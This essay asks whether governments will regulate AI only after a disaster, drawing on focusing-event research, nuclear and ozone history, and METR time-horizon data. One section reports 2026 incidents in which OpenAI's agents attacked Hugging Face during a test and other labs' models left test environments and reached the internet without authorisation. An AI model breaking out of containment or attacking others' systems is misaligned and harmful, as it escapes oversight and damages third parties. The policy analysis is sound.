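Britain passed its first factory law 31 years before it had inspectors who could enforce such a law. People who worry about AI often doubt that governments will have nearly that long, and many also expect governments to do little until AI causes a disaster. If they are right about both, and the first disaster is very bad, people will have little chance to apply the lessons of earlier technologies.

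### What a disaster changes

A *warning event* is a visible accident or attack that turns an abstract danger into political pressure for rules. Political scientists call these *focusing events*. John Kingdon, who made the idea well known in 1984, thought that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. A sudden event can briefly bring them together.

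Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He counts an event as focusing if it is sudden and rare, if it does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and if officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most such events change which issues dominate a field. Interest groups then often try to widen the argument or contain it. None of this guarantees a law, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that the effect varies over time and across policy fields.

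A disaster can help a stalled law pass. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Lawmakers passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. They already knew that tankers leak and had bills ready, but the spill made it embarrassing to keep blocking them.

An event can't create public pressure while it stays secret. Stanislav Petrov's false alarm in 1983 was among the most frightening moments of the Cold War, but it created none at the time because the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

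### Five warning events

| Event | What experts already knew | What the event added | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Physicists had warned officials of an arms race | Proof that the bomb worked, and a destroyed city | An American law on atomic energy within a year; international control failed |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Strategists had written about accidental war, and test-ban talks had begun in 1958 | Two leaders' own fear of losing control | A hotline and a partial test ban within a year, both still in force |
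| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | A valve had stuck open in the same way at another plant | Public alarm and a presidential inquiry | Emergency-planning rules and the industry's own inspectors, both still in place |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Soviet engineers had seen that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power | Fallout in countries with no say over the reactor | A treaty on reporting accidents within six months, still in force |
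| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Chemists had warned about CFCs since 1974 | A measured loss far larger than anyone had predicted | The Montreal Protocol in 1987, which governments later tightened |

In all five cases experts knew about the danger beforehand, sometimes in detail. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn its other customers. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they made the same mistake 18 months later.

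The Cuban crisis killed very few people, so a warning event doesn't have to cause mass deaths, but it does have to frighten people who can act. American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to escort it home, as Minval recounts. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen how little they controlled, but they agreed only on measures that left their arsenals alone, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles.

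The ozone hole supports the disaster-first theory less than people tend to assume. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before anyone reported a hole. Governments signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their measurements from Antarctica. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, later played down the hole's influence on the talks, because scientists had not yet proved what caused it. The hole probably did make the public and politicians more anxious, but the negotiations were already under way.

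Other rules were made without a disaster of the kind they were meant to prevent. American law required private reactors to have a licence from 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened, although legislators already knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. That was easier than most arms control because nobody had to give up anything they already relied on, whereas AI companies would have to give up products they expect to sell.

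Disasters aren't necessary for new rules, but they can end a long argument quickly when somebody has a proposal ready. After Chernobyl, diplomats wrote a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents in a few months, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. How long a rule lasts seems to depend on what it requires. The test ban and the reporting treaty required little of their members, and the American reactor rules gave a permanent agency more to enforce. Even after Hiroshima, international control of the bomb would have required the Soviet Union to give up a great deal.

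Waiting for a disaster also risks producing a rule that addresses only the dangers that disaster exposed. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, American law required ships to carry more. The *Eastland*, a Chicago excursion steamer that was already top-heavy, took on extra boats and rafts in July 1915. It rolled over at the dock three weeks later, killing 844 people.

### Do the AI incidents of 2026 count?

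In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without authorisation, according to Minval.

The essay argues that these incidents seem unlikely on their own to sustain the political pressure needed for lasting oversight, because they are remote from most people's daily lives and have not caused large-scale damage. It also argues that AI has not yet had a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but that the world can't wait for one.

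The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could happen. Officials and the public learned about OpenAI's part in it at about the same time, though only after the company had worked out what its agents had done. Whether anyone behaved differently afterwards is a harder test.

The companies responded to the incidents to some extent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up significantly after the company's response to the breach. Some of the increase came earlier, so the breach can't account for all of it. The September accord at the White House and the promises to admit outside evaluators also came after the incidents. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked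 out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that six METR employees are to have "employee-like" access to Anthropic's premises and researchers. But a company can withdraw such access once people stop paying attention.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a response to the incident. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

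The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and the model was unreleased. The mistake differs from the one on the *Eastland*, but both come from writing a rule before thinking through the accident. The bill is still in committee, so Congress could fix it with a few words.

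Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI in September, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend, the Republican Josh Hawley summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) also describes a lawsuit that an advocacy group filed the day before the hearing, asking a Californian court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

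By early December Congress had still not passed a law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists several competing ideas, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, but finds no consensus on which to adopt. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Legislators also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. One bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, as Lieu also wants. President Trump remains opposed to anything that might slow the industry.

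Democrats will control Congress from January, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. In late November the Republican congressman Brian Fitzpatrick cited the agents' attack in calling for international guardrails, and he compared AI with climate change as a problem one country can't deal with alone (CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*). He had just lost his seat, which makes his call weaker evidence of Republican support.

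In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A single poll can't show how much of this concern came from the incidents, and company leaders were also issuing their own warnings that autumn. AP links some of the urgency in Washington in December to a separate worry that advanced Nvidia chips could have reached China.

Public support may also achieve less than campaigners hope. A new group, Irreplaceable, has modelled its campaign to halt frontier AI on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement drew hundreds of thousands to a rally in New York in 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year. The superpowers never froze their arsenals, though the movement may have made later arms talks more attractive to politicians.

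The incidents gave legislators a concrete example that some were still using four months later, so the claim that they were too remote to matter is already partly wrong. The essay may yet be right about lasting oversight, because the incidents have so far produced only promises, hearings and drafts. That isn't unusually slow, since new emergency-planning rules came 17 months after Three Mile Island, and by early December less than five months had passed since the breach.

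The strongest alarm among safety researchers came after METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, then said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones calls fears on that timescale an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. The ozone hole was also discovered through measurement, and governments took it seriously. But the British scientists who found it published their readings, and satellite data soon confirmed them, whereas outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. METR's report also came out in the same week as the midterm elections.

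### METR's time horizon

People often use a different METR measurement, the *time horizon*, to judge whether governments have time. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

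*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In more recent estimates, the doubling time is around four months. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate and eightfold at the four-month rate.

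The latest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that one model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of about three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has to guess how long a person would need.

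Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress remained exponential on some kinds of task, but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, for instance, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows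 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How many doublings fit into a treaty

The table shows how long governments took to produce a binding rule in each history, and how many times the time horizon would double over the same period. The period starts from a warning event in the last three rows and from an earlier warning in the others, except for AT&T, where it starts from the government's lawsuit.

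| From | To | Time | Doublings, one every 4 months | Doublings, one every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls's bomb calculation, March 1940 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | 30 years | 90 | 51 |
| American science academy's report on global warming, October 1979 | Kyoto Protocol in force, February 2005 | 25 years | 76 | 43 |
| First paper on CFCs and ozone, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 15 years | 44 | 25 |
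| Castle Bravo's fallout, March 1954 | Partial test ban in force, October 1963 | 10 years | 29 | 16 |
| Antitrust suit against AT&T, January 1949 | Consent decree, January 1956 | 7 years | 21 | 12 |
| First paper on CFCs and ozone, June 1974 | American rule against most CFC sprays, March 1978 | 4 years | 11 | 6 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Emergency-planning rule, August 1980 | 17 months | 4 | 2 |
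| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban in force, October 1963 | 12 months | 3 | 2 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaty on reporting accidents in force, October 1986 | 6 months | 1.5 | 1 |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. Climate policy took 109 years if we count from Arrhenius's 1896 calculation. The test ban appears twice because it came almost ten years after the fallout that made testing notorious, but only one year after the Cuban crisis. The crisis is probably much of the reason the ban then came so quickly, though negotiators had already been working on one for several years.

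The large numbers in the table are useless as forecasts. Starting from 12 hours, 44 doublings would produce a horizon of about 24 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. The trend will stop or lose its meaning long before then. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. The long rows do support the conclusion, at either rate, that if a treaty takes 15 years, AI will by then be very different from what its negotiators first discussed.

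The rows covering short periods are more informative. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches about 34 hours after six months, the time the Chernobyl treaty took. After 17 months, the period given for Three Mile Island, it passes 220 hours, or more than five working weeks. Those are big changes, but a government could plan for them.

Even these figures may exaggerate what happens in real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with clear right answers select for tidy tasks. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work also grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply.

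The same company's figures show the horizon growing rapidly at lower success rates. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their October rate on the longer tasks was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long, so the horizon at a success rate of about one in four more than doubled in seven months. Naam is right that an agent that fails half the time can't replace a researcher. But for a hacker who can easily try again, the horizon at a lower success rate may be the relevant measure.

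A time horizon also measures capability rather than danger, and some rules stay useful as capability grows. A limit on training compute may need changing every year, but a duty to report a break-in within 15 days works just as well after the time horizon has doubled ten times. The Chernobyl treaty was a reporting rule of this kind. Governments can also act much faster than they did in any of the cases in the table when they already have the legal power. The export control on Anthropic's models in June 2026 needed neither a new law nor a disaster.

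New laws take longer, but the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules. If Congress passed it in December 2026, as Lieu wants, the rules would be due in March 2027, eight months and about two doublings after the breach. The rules might not apply to a repeat of the breach unless Congress first removes the bill's exemption for testing.

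## Whether imperfect comparisons are still worth making

People who have to decide quickly tend to rely on precedents, so politicians will probably keep comparing AI with nuclear weapons whatever scholars say about the differences. Some scholars accept that nuclear history offers no blueprint for AI but think it is still worth studying.

### Uses that don't need a close likeness

Hatz makes the fullest case for this position. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "lessons from", then checked the reference lists of the works found. The review sorts these studies into four groups and finds that authors in every group often use the nuclear comparison in ways that don't require AI to be much like a bomb.

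One use of imperfect comparisons is to borrow concepts. Hatz's examples include a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the mutual fear of an arms race with the uncertainty of a race for a patent. In the model, spending on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The modelled risk is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

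Scholars also look for warnings in history. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that complex safety technology is hard to share without a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. AI rivals that promise to share safety methods could face the same problem.

Finally, the history makes bold proposals easier to discuss. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists several current ones, including a worldwide moratorium on frontier development and an international monopoly on advanced research, and notes that many have precedents in plans to control nuclear weapons. It suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do.

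Hatz's defence makes the comparison rather too easy to justify. Hatz counts it as a lesson whether a nuclear policy turns out to work for AI or not, so no result could show that the comparison was a waste of time. The selection of studies adds to the problem, because the review leaves out works that recommend nothing. If a scholar studied the Baruch Plan and found nothing in it for AI, that work would probably not be among the 43.

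A fairer test is whether people learn something from nuclear history that they couldn't have learned more easily elsewhere. Stafford and colleagues' model does well on this test, since anyone can examine its assumptions without believing that AI resembles a bomb. Ding's study does too, because few other rivals have tried to share such sensitive safety technology. Warnings against an "IAEA for AI" are useful mainly because Altman and others had proposed one. Using nuclear history to make bold proposals respectable is the weakest of the three uses, because it works just as well for bad ideas. In 2024, a congressional commission used the same history as its model for a race to advanced AI.

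The comparison also has a drawback, which is that scholars may use nuclear concepts to argue for restraint and find that politicians take up only the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States and China use talk of an arms race to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

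### Matching the precedent to the conditions

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2024) examines four technologies rather than picking a single best comparison, and asks what AI would have to be like for the rules governing each one to suit it. Which rules suit AI depends mainly on how dangerous it is, how many resources it takes to build, whether governments can control some physical part of it, and whether people agree about the danger.

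| If AI turns out to be | Vermeer would look to |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology: an international body, and shared benefits for countries that don't build their own |
| Low in risk | The internet: standards that engineers and companies agree among themselves |
| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering: norms that researchers work out with trusted public bodies |

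He includes encryption, his fourth technology, mostly as a warning. The American government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading by using export controls, but it couldn't stop people from sharing the software. The controls also led companies to sell weakened versions abroad. In 2023 researchers found a security hole linked to this practice in a radio standard that emergency services use.

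Efforts to restrain genetic engineering have both succeeded and failed. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might give people cancer. Many leading scientists voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. According to one participant, laboratories everywhere had observed the pause. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite his country's rules and public calls for a moratorium. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

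Vermeer attributes the difference largely to consensus. In the 1970s a small group of researchers had to settle a narrow technical question about safety. The later dispute involved far more people, more money and hard ethical questions. He therefore doubts that a moratorium on AI would work without agreement about the risks, and notes that many of the people who wrote or signed a 2023 call for a pause promptly ignored it.

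This is a better method than arguing over which technology AI resembles most, but it isn't easy to apply. Vermeer says that AI "is like all these examples, and none of them". A frontier model, for example, fits the first row of the table while a company is training it, and the third as soon as somebody publishes the weights. Governments may therefore need two sets of rules for the same model. The second row is hard to apply because people can misjudge the risk. Vermeer says the internet's founders largely failed to foresee its dangers to human safety and national security.

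### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

Anyone who compares AI with nuclear history still has to choose which part of that history to use. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, in their 2024 essay for CISAC, object that this comparison invites the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, because they expect AI's harm to spread unpredictably from one system to another. Their examples are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, which were already doing damage at the time.

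It matters whether AI is compared to nuclear war or to nuclear winter, because the two suggest different reasons for restraint. In a nuclear war the danger comes from the enemy, so the natural response is deterrence. A nuclear winter would ruin the attacker's own harvests even if nobody fired back. A country that built an AI system it couldn't control would also be among the victims, so it would have a reason to hold back whatever its rivals did. This reasoning fits runaway AI better than disinformation, the harm Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack stress.

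Some evidence suggests that fear of nuclear winter influenced leaders. Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues argue that the theory helped to end the arms build-up (reported in Informed Comment, 2023). Reagan and Gorbachev both cited it when they began to reduce their arsenals, and the world's stock of warheads has since fallen from over 65,000 to about 12,000. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, and leaders often cite science to support decisions they already want to make.

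Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked experts whether research on smaller nuclear wars, which might not cause a nuclear winter, could make leaders more willing to fight such a war. An AI researcher who announced a "safe" level of capability might face the same question.

### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

Some critics think people should largely stop using analogies to argue about AI risk. Ajeya Cotra once repeated a comparison between training an AI system and raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul its owner as an adult. But people also raise golden retrievers, which rarely maul anyone. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a well-behaved system could become dangerous but not how likely that is, and listeners can easily mistake a vivid picture for evidence.

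These critics don't object to analogies that only explain an idea. They also accept past cases as evidence when someone has collected a proper *reference class*, a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens. The set has to include cases that count against the collector's view, which people trying to win an argument usually leave out.

Nobody has a tested theory of how future AI systems will behave, so the alternatives to analogy are also shaky. Even extending current trends requires choosing which trends to extend. Historical comparisons are also easier to check than comparisons with animals, because anyone can look up what the Baruch Plan proposed and why the Soviet Union objected. But people can choose histories as selectively as they choose animals, citing the Montreal Protocol to argue for an AI treaty or the Kyoto Protocol to argue against one.

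### Korea, Munich and the Vietnam War

Choosing comparisons selectively matters more if the comparisons shape decisions than if they only justify decisions already made. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to find out which was true of the American decision to fight in Vietnam. He concludes that the comparisons shaped the decision.

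Officials mainly had three comparisons in mind. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, but war came anyway, which suggested that backing down would only encourage the communists. In Korea, American troops had saved the South after the North invaded in 1950, but China had entered the war when the Americans pushed deep into the North. This suggested that the United States could win in Vietnam if it didn't invade North Vietnam. The third was Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. In 1965 President Johnson sent ground troops to South Vietnam and bombed the North without invading it, much in line with the lesson from Korea.

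In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote a long memorandum to other officials arguing that South Vietnam was not Korea. During the Korean War, South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a series of weak governments and was fighting an insurgency. In effect, Ball checked whether the conditions for applying the lessons of Korea to Vietnam were met and found that they weren't, but he didn't persuade his colleagues.

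Khong's evidence has the usual limit of a case study, since nobody can find out what Johnson would have done without the Korean War. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a good checklist will prevent bad comparisons. Weber and Wang (2025) set out detailed steps for policymakers who want to borrow a policy that succeeded elsewhere, but these steps can help only if the policymakers are willing to change their minds.

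### Do comparisons change public opinion?

*From tools to thieves* (2025) cites decades of psychological research that, it says, shows metaphors for things like crime and illness can change people's behaviour without their noticing. In an experiment on descriptions of AI, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found much less effect. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States who answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages of articles. Some read that AI systems "think" and "make decisions", while others read the same material in more mechanical language. The wording had little or no effect on their views about matters such as losing control of AI or whether safety testing works.

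A separate group of 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their views changed substantially. One of the articles warned that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The result doesn't show that the nuclear comparison changed anyone's mind, because the articles' other warnings may have caused the entire change, and no group read the same articles without the comparison.

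### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, tested whether experts predict better when they use analogies systematically. They used descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between countries over river water. For each one, participants predicted which of several possible decisions the parties had made.

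Experts who relied on their own judgement did badly. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and found that the experts were right 32% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 28%. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, the 68 forecasts that experts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, and the 35 made with low confidence were right 41% of the time. With so few forecasts, that gap could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident experts more.

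In the structured version, experts listed past cases similar to the conflict, rated how similar each one was and noted which of the possible decisions it pointed to. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers, so the experts couldn't simply overrule their own cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, report these results:

| Method | Correct forecasts |
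|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who thought of at least two and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Working together didn't improve the forecasts. The results support using analogies carefully, but even the careful method was wrong more than half the time. The 60% figure comes from a selected group, whose members may have known more or had easier conflicts to predict.

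AI is harder to forecast than a pay dispute. Nurses have gone on strike many times, and a forecaster can look up how those disputes ended, but nobody has ever negotiated a treaty on superintelligence. However, the best forecasters in the experiment only needed experience of the closest analogy, and some people have inspected nuclear plants or negotiated missile treaties. They would be better to ask than experts who know the cases only from books. Having people act out the parties to a conflict may work better still. INFORMS reports that this reduced forecasting errors by 47% in an earlier study by Green.

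A structured method doesn't stop people from choosing slanted cases. Green and Armstrong later applied theirs to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". They searched the literature for comparable cases and asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest more. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". The word "alarm" can itself bias the choice of cases, since anyone asked for examples of "alarm" will probably think of false alarms. Similarly, someone looking for past cases similar to "AI panics" would find different ones from someone looking for "early warnings about technology".

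### Five cases and a forecast

An example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that the United States and China will both be bound by a limit on AI within ten years. She picks five earlier attempts to limit something and checks whether each led to a limit that bound the main countries concerned within ten years of the first serious proposal or talks. She also rates each case's similarity to AI from 0 to 10. The outcomes are real, but the ratings are invented, so the resulting percentages are only illustrative.

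| Attempt | Similarity | Limit in force within ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, from 1946 | 7 | No |
| Ban on nuclear tests, from 1954 | 6 | Yes, a partial one in 1963 |
| Limits on missile defences, from 1967 | 7 | Yes, in 1972 |
| Limits on chemicals that destroy ozone, from 1982 | 3 | Yes, in 1989 |
| Limits on carbon dioxide, from 1988 | 5 | No |

The ratings add up to 28, and the successful cases account for 16 of those points, so her estimate is 16/28, or 57%.

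A pessimistic colleague might drop two of the successes, the ozone treaty because chemists were developing substitutes and missile defences because satellites could see the sites. He might replace them with the complete ban on nuclear tests, which governments began negotiating in 1994 and which had not taken effect ten years later, and the talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 and had produced no treaty by 2024. If he rated these 6 and 7, the successes would account for 6 of 31 points and the estimate would fall to 19%.

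An optimist would keep the successes and replace the two failures. He could argue that the 1946 plan was about ownership and that cutting carbon costs too much to be a fair comparison. In their place he would add the treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit, which took effect seven years after Eisenhower proposed such a ban in 1960, and the ban on biological weapons, which took effect within seven years of a British proposal in 1968. All five cases would then be successes, so the estimate would be 100% whatever ratings he gave them.

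A common way to avoid such extreme answers is to ignore the ratings and add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each list. The three estimates then become 57%, 29% and 86%, which is still a very wide range. The estimates also depend on how success is defined. The optimist counted the ban on biological weapons as a success, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

The exercise is more useful for comparing the successes with the failures. Each superpower could check the partial test ban and the limits on missile defences largely from outside the other's territory. The 1946 plan would have put international managers and inspectors on Soviet soil, and nobody can tell from outside whether a person or a machine chose a weapon's target. So the analyst would learn more by finding out whether the United States and China could monitor each other's data centres than by adjusting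 her 57%. But she noticed this pattern after she knew the outcomes, and it has at least one exception. The United States Senate rejected the complete test ban in 1999, although the treaty has a good monitoring network.
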